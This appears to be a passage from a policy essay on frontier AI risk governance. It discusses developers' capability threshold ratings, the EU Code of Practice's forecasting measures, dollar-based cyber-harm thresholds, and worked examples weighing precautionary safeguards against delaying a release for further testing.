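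| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Treated as having it |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Help with new chemical or biological weapons | Treated as not having it |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cyber | Not ruled out |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cyber | Designated as Critical |

In September, Anthropic made the same judgement about Claude Opus 5.5, placing it at the first of the two chemical and biological thresholds but not the second. Anthropic's wording for Opus 5, that it would "treat the model as having" the first capability, could describe either a demonstrated capability or a precaution. A forecaster who uses such a rating as evidence needs to know which, because a precautionary rating may reflect the developer's caution more than the model's capability.

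### What the EU Code asks for

The European Union has a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with its AI Act. Its safety chapter, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), includes these commitments:

| Measure | What signatories provide |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | "estimates of timelines" for exceeding the highest risk tier their models have reached, which "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions", with "underlying assumptions and uncertainties" |
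| 3.3 | An analysis that uses "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" |
| 3.4 | An estimate of "the probability and severity of harm", which "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative" |
| 4.1 | A safety margin for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties", such as "capability improvements after the time of assessment" |
| 7.2 | The "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which their reasons for accepting the risk "would no longer hold" |
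| 7.3 | "explanations of uncertainties and assumptions about how the model would be used" |

Under Measure 4.2, signatories go ahead with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable, so the burden of proof is on the developer. Samwald and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle where scientific data "does not yet permit a complete assessment".

Developers can comply with Measure 3.4 by reporting a risk as "moderate" or as a 2–5% chance of €1–3 billion in damage, but later evidence could contradict only the second estimate. The measures also call for a forecast of when a model will exceed the current tier, but not of how much harm to expect if it does.

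The safety margin could partly make up for this. In *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample framework on METR's website, the size of the margin depends on the level of uncertainty. In the earlier invented example, AI raised the median loss to $10 million a year, with a 90% interval of up to $154 million. If the highest acceptable loss is $100 million, the median is within the limit but the 95th percentile is above it. Without AI, both are within the limit because the interval ended at $9 million.

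Developers send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, which has to judge whether the forecasts are reasonable. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting worried that the office lacked the capacity to follow frontier AI developments and urged it to set up a foresight unit.

Competition may also weaken the rule. Some developers' frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which may let a developer advance a model's capabilities if competitors have already released potentially unsafe systems. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that in July 2026 the AI Office told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances.

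### Thresholds in dollars

Developers' thresholds are hard to compare. OpenAI's cyber levels describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes the extra harm it would cause, so the same model could cross one and not the other. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a report from the University of California, Berkeley, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) criticise many thresholds for relying only on capability tests or narrow scenarios. They want thresholds to be quantitative, so that developers can see when they are getting close. They recommend Bayesian networks, the kind of diagram SaferAI uses, which can combine test results with other evidence and be updated as more evidence arrives. They illustrate the method with phishing but do not propose a single definitive threshold.

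Anterola and colleagues do calculate a figure. They estimate expected harm in much the same way as SaferAI, subtract the harm expected without AI, and adjust for how widely the developer releases the model:

**extra harm = exposure × (expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI)**

Exposure is 1 if anyone can use the model through a public service, lower if only approved customers can, and possibly higher if anyone can download and modify the model. The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year (90% interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion). To keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year, exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of the public-service level, which implies that a public release would add about $67 billion a year in harm.

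The required exposure is much less certain than it looks. It depends on the $500 billion estimate. At the low end of that estimate's interval it would be about 7.5%, and at the high end 0.75%. Anterola and colleagues also chose the other inputs for illustration. They took the $1 billion limit from a California law that applies it to a single incident, while their figure is a yearly total. That limit is 0.2% of the estimated cost of cybercrime, so nobody could tell from total losses whether a model had exceeded it.

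They propose requiring stronger safeguards when a model completes The Last Ones often enough for the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero, regardless of these dollar figures. They meant this to prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, but with the type of interval they chose, a single success is enough. One success in ten attempts gives a lower limit of 0.25%. The trigger also requires developers to show that the model has the capability, so GPT-5.3-Codex would not have met it, although OpenAI had already applied safeguards as a precaution. For biological risks, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a number.

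A regulator could instead limit the chance that losses exceed a stated amount. The choice matters because the two kinds of limit respond differently to uncertainty. In this invented example, σ is the width of the forecast on a log10 scale, as before:

| Median yearly loss | σ | Expected loss | Chance of more than $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.40 | $15 million | 0.6% |
| $10 million | 0.72 | $40 million | 8% |
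| $200 million | 0.40 | $310 million | 77% |
| $200 million | 0.72 | $790 million | 66% |

If the median stays the same, wider uncertainty always raises the expected loss here, because the largest possible losses pull up the mean. It raises the chance of a loss above $100 million when the median is below that amount, but lowers the chance when the median is above it. Under a limit on expected loss, developers therefore always gain from reducing uncertainty. Under a limit on the chance of a large loss, a developer whose model is dangerous enough to put the median above $100 million could report a lower chance by claiming to know less.

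### Can ignorance justify any restriction?

An obvious objection to this precaution is that it has no limit. No finite number of tests can completely rule out a dangerous capability, so a regulator could ban any model if "we cannot rule it out" were reason enough. Precaution also has drawbacks. Anthropic accepts that its filters may sometimes block legitimate requests, and Samwald and colleagues recognise that safeguards against biological risks can make a model less useful for medical research.

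Supporters of precaution can reply that mistakes harm someone whether or not developers wait for proof. If a developer waits for proof before adding safeguards, it earns money from the model in the meantime, and the public bears the losses if the model turns out to be dangerous. Proof can also come too late. For example, newer models had replaced the ones in Hong and colleagues' trial of laboratory novices before the results appeared. Requiring proof of danger also gives developers a reason not to look for it.

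Being unable to rule out a harm is a good reason for some precaution, but not for unlimited precaution. Suppose a model might enable a loss of $1 billion. A $5 million filter that would prevent half the loss is worthwhile if the chance of the loss is above 1%. A $400 million ban that would prevent all of it is worthwhile on its own only if the chance is above 40%. A developer who can say only that the chance is between 2% and 20% still knows enough to use the filter and reject the ban.

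The objection is harder to answer when nobody knows how large the loss could be. If the loss could be $1 trillion, the ban is worthwhile at any chance above 0.04%, and few tests could rule out a chance that small. A regulator that justifies a costly restriction by the size of a possible disaster should therefore have evidence that a disaster of that size could happen, and say what would lead it to lift the restriction.

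### When better evidence is worth a delay

A developer who cannot rule out a capability can also pay for a better test. In an invented example, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. If it is, releasing it with ordinary safeguards would cause an expected loss of $200 million in the first year. Strong safeguards would prevent this loss, but would block $30 million of useful work whether or not the model is dangerous. Strong safeguards are better if the chance of danger is above 15% (30 ÷ 200), so without more evidence the developer should use them.

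A two-month trial would correctly flag 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. The developer would use strong safeguards only if the trial flagged the model:

**chance of a flag = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%**

**expected cost = 0.26 × $30 million + 0.2 × 0.1 × $200 million = $11.8 million**

The trial therefore saves $18.2 million on average. If it costs $2 million to run and each month of delay costs $5 million, the total cost is $12 million and the trial is worthwhile. At $10 million per month of delay, the trial is not worthwhile because the total cost rises to $22 million, more than it saves.

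The saving also depends on what the developer believed beforehand:

| Chance of danger before the trial | Best choice without it | Average saving from the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Ordinary safeguards | $0.1 million |
| 15% | Either | $20.4 million |
| 20% | Strong safeguards | $18.2 million |
| 60% | Strong safeguards | $0.6 million |

At 2% and 60%, even a surprising result would only move the chance of danger to about 15%, where both choices are equally good, so the trial has almost no benefit. "We cannot rule it out" is true in all four rows, so a reader who knows only that can't tell whether the developer should delay the release for a trial.

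The developer can often do better than delay by releasing the model with strong safeguards, running the trial during the first two months, and relaxing the safeguards if the trial does not flag the model. If the costs are spread evenly over the year, the expected total is about $17 million, compared with $24 million for delaying. Anthropic did something similar when it released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections and kept testing. But this works only if the safeguards are effective and the developer keeps control of the model. Once people can download a model and remove its safeguards, the developer cannot take it back, so the trial has to come first.
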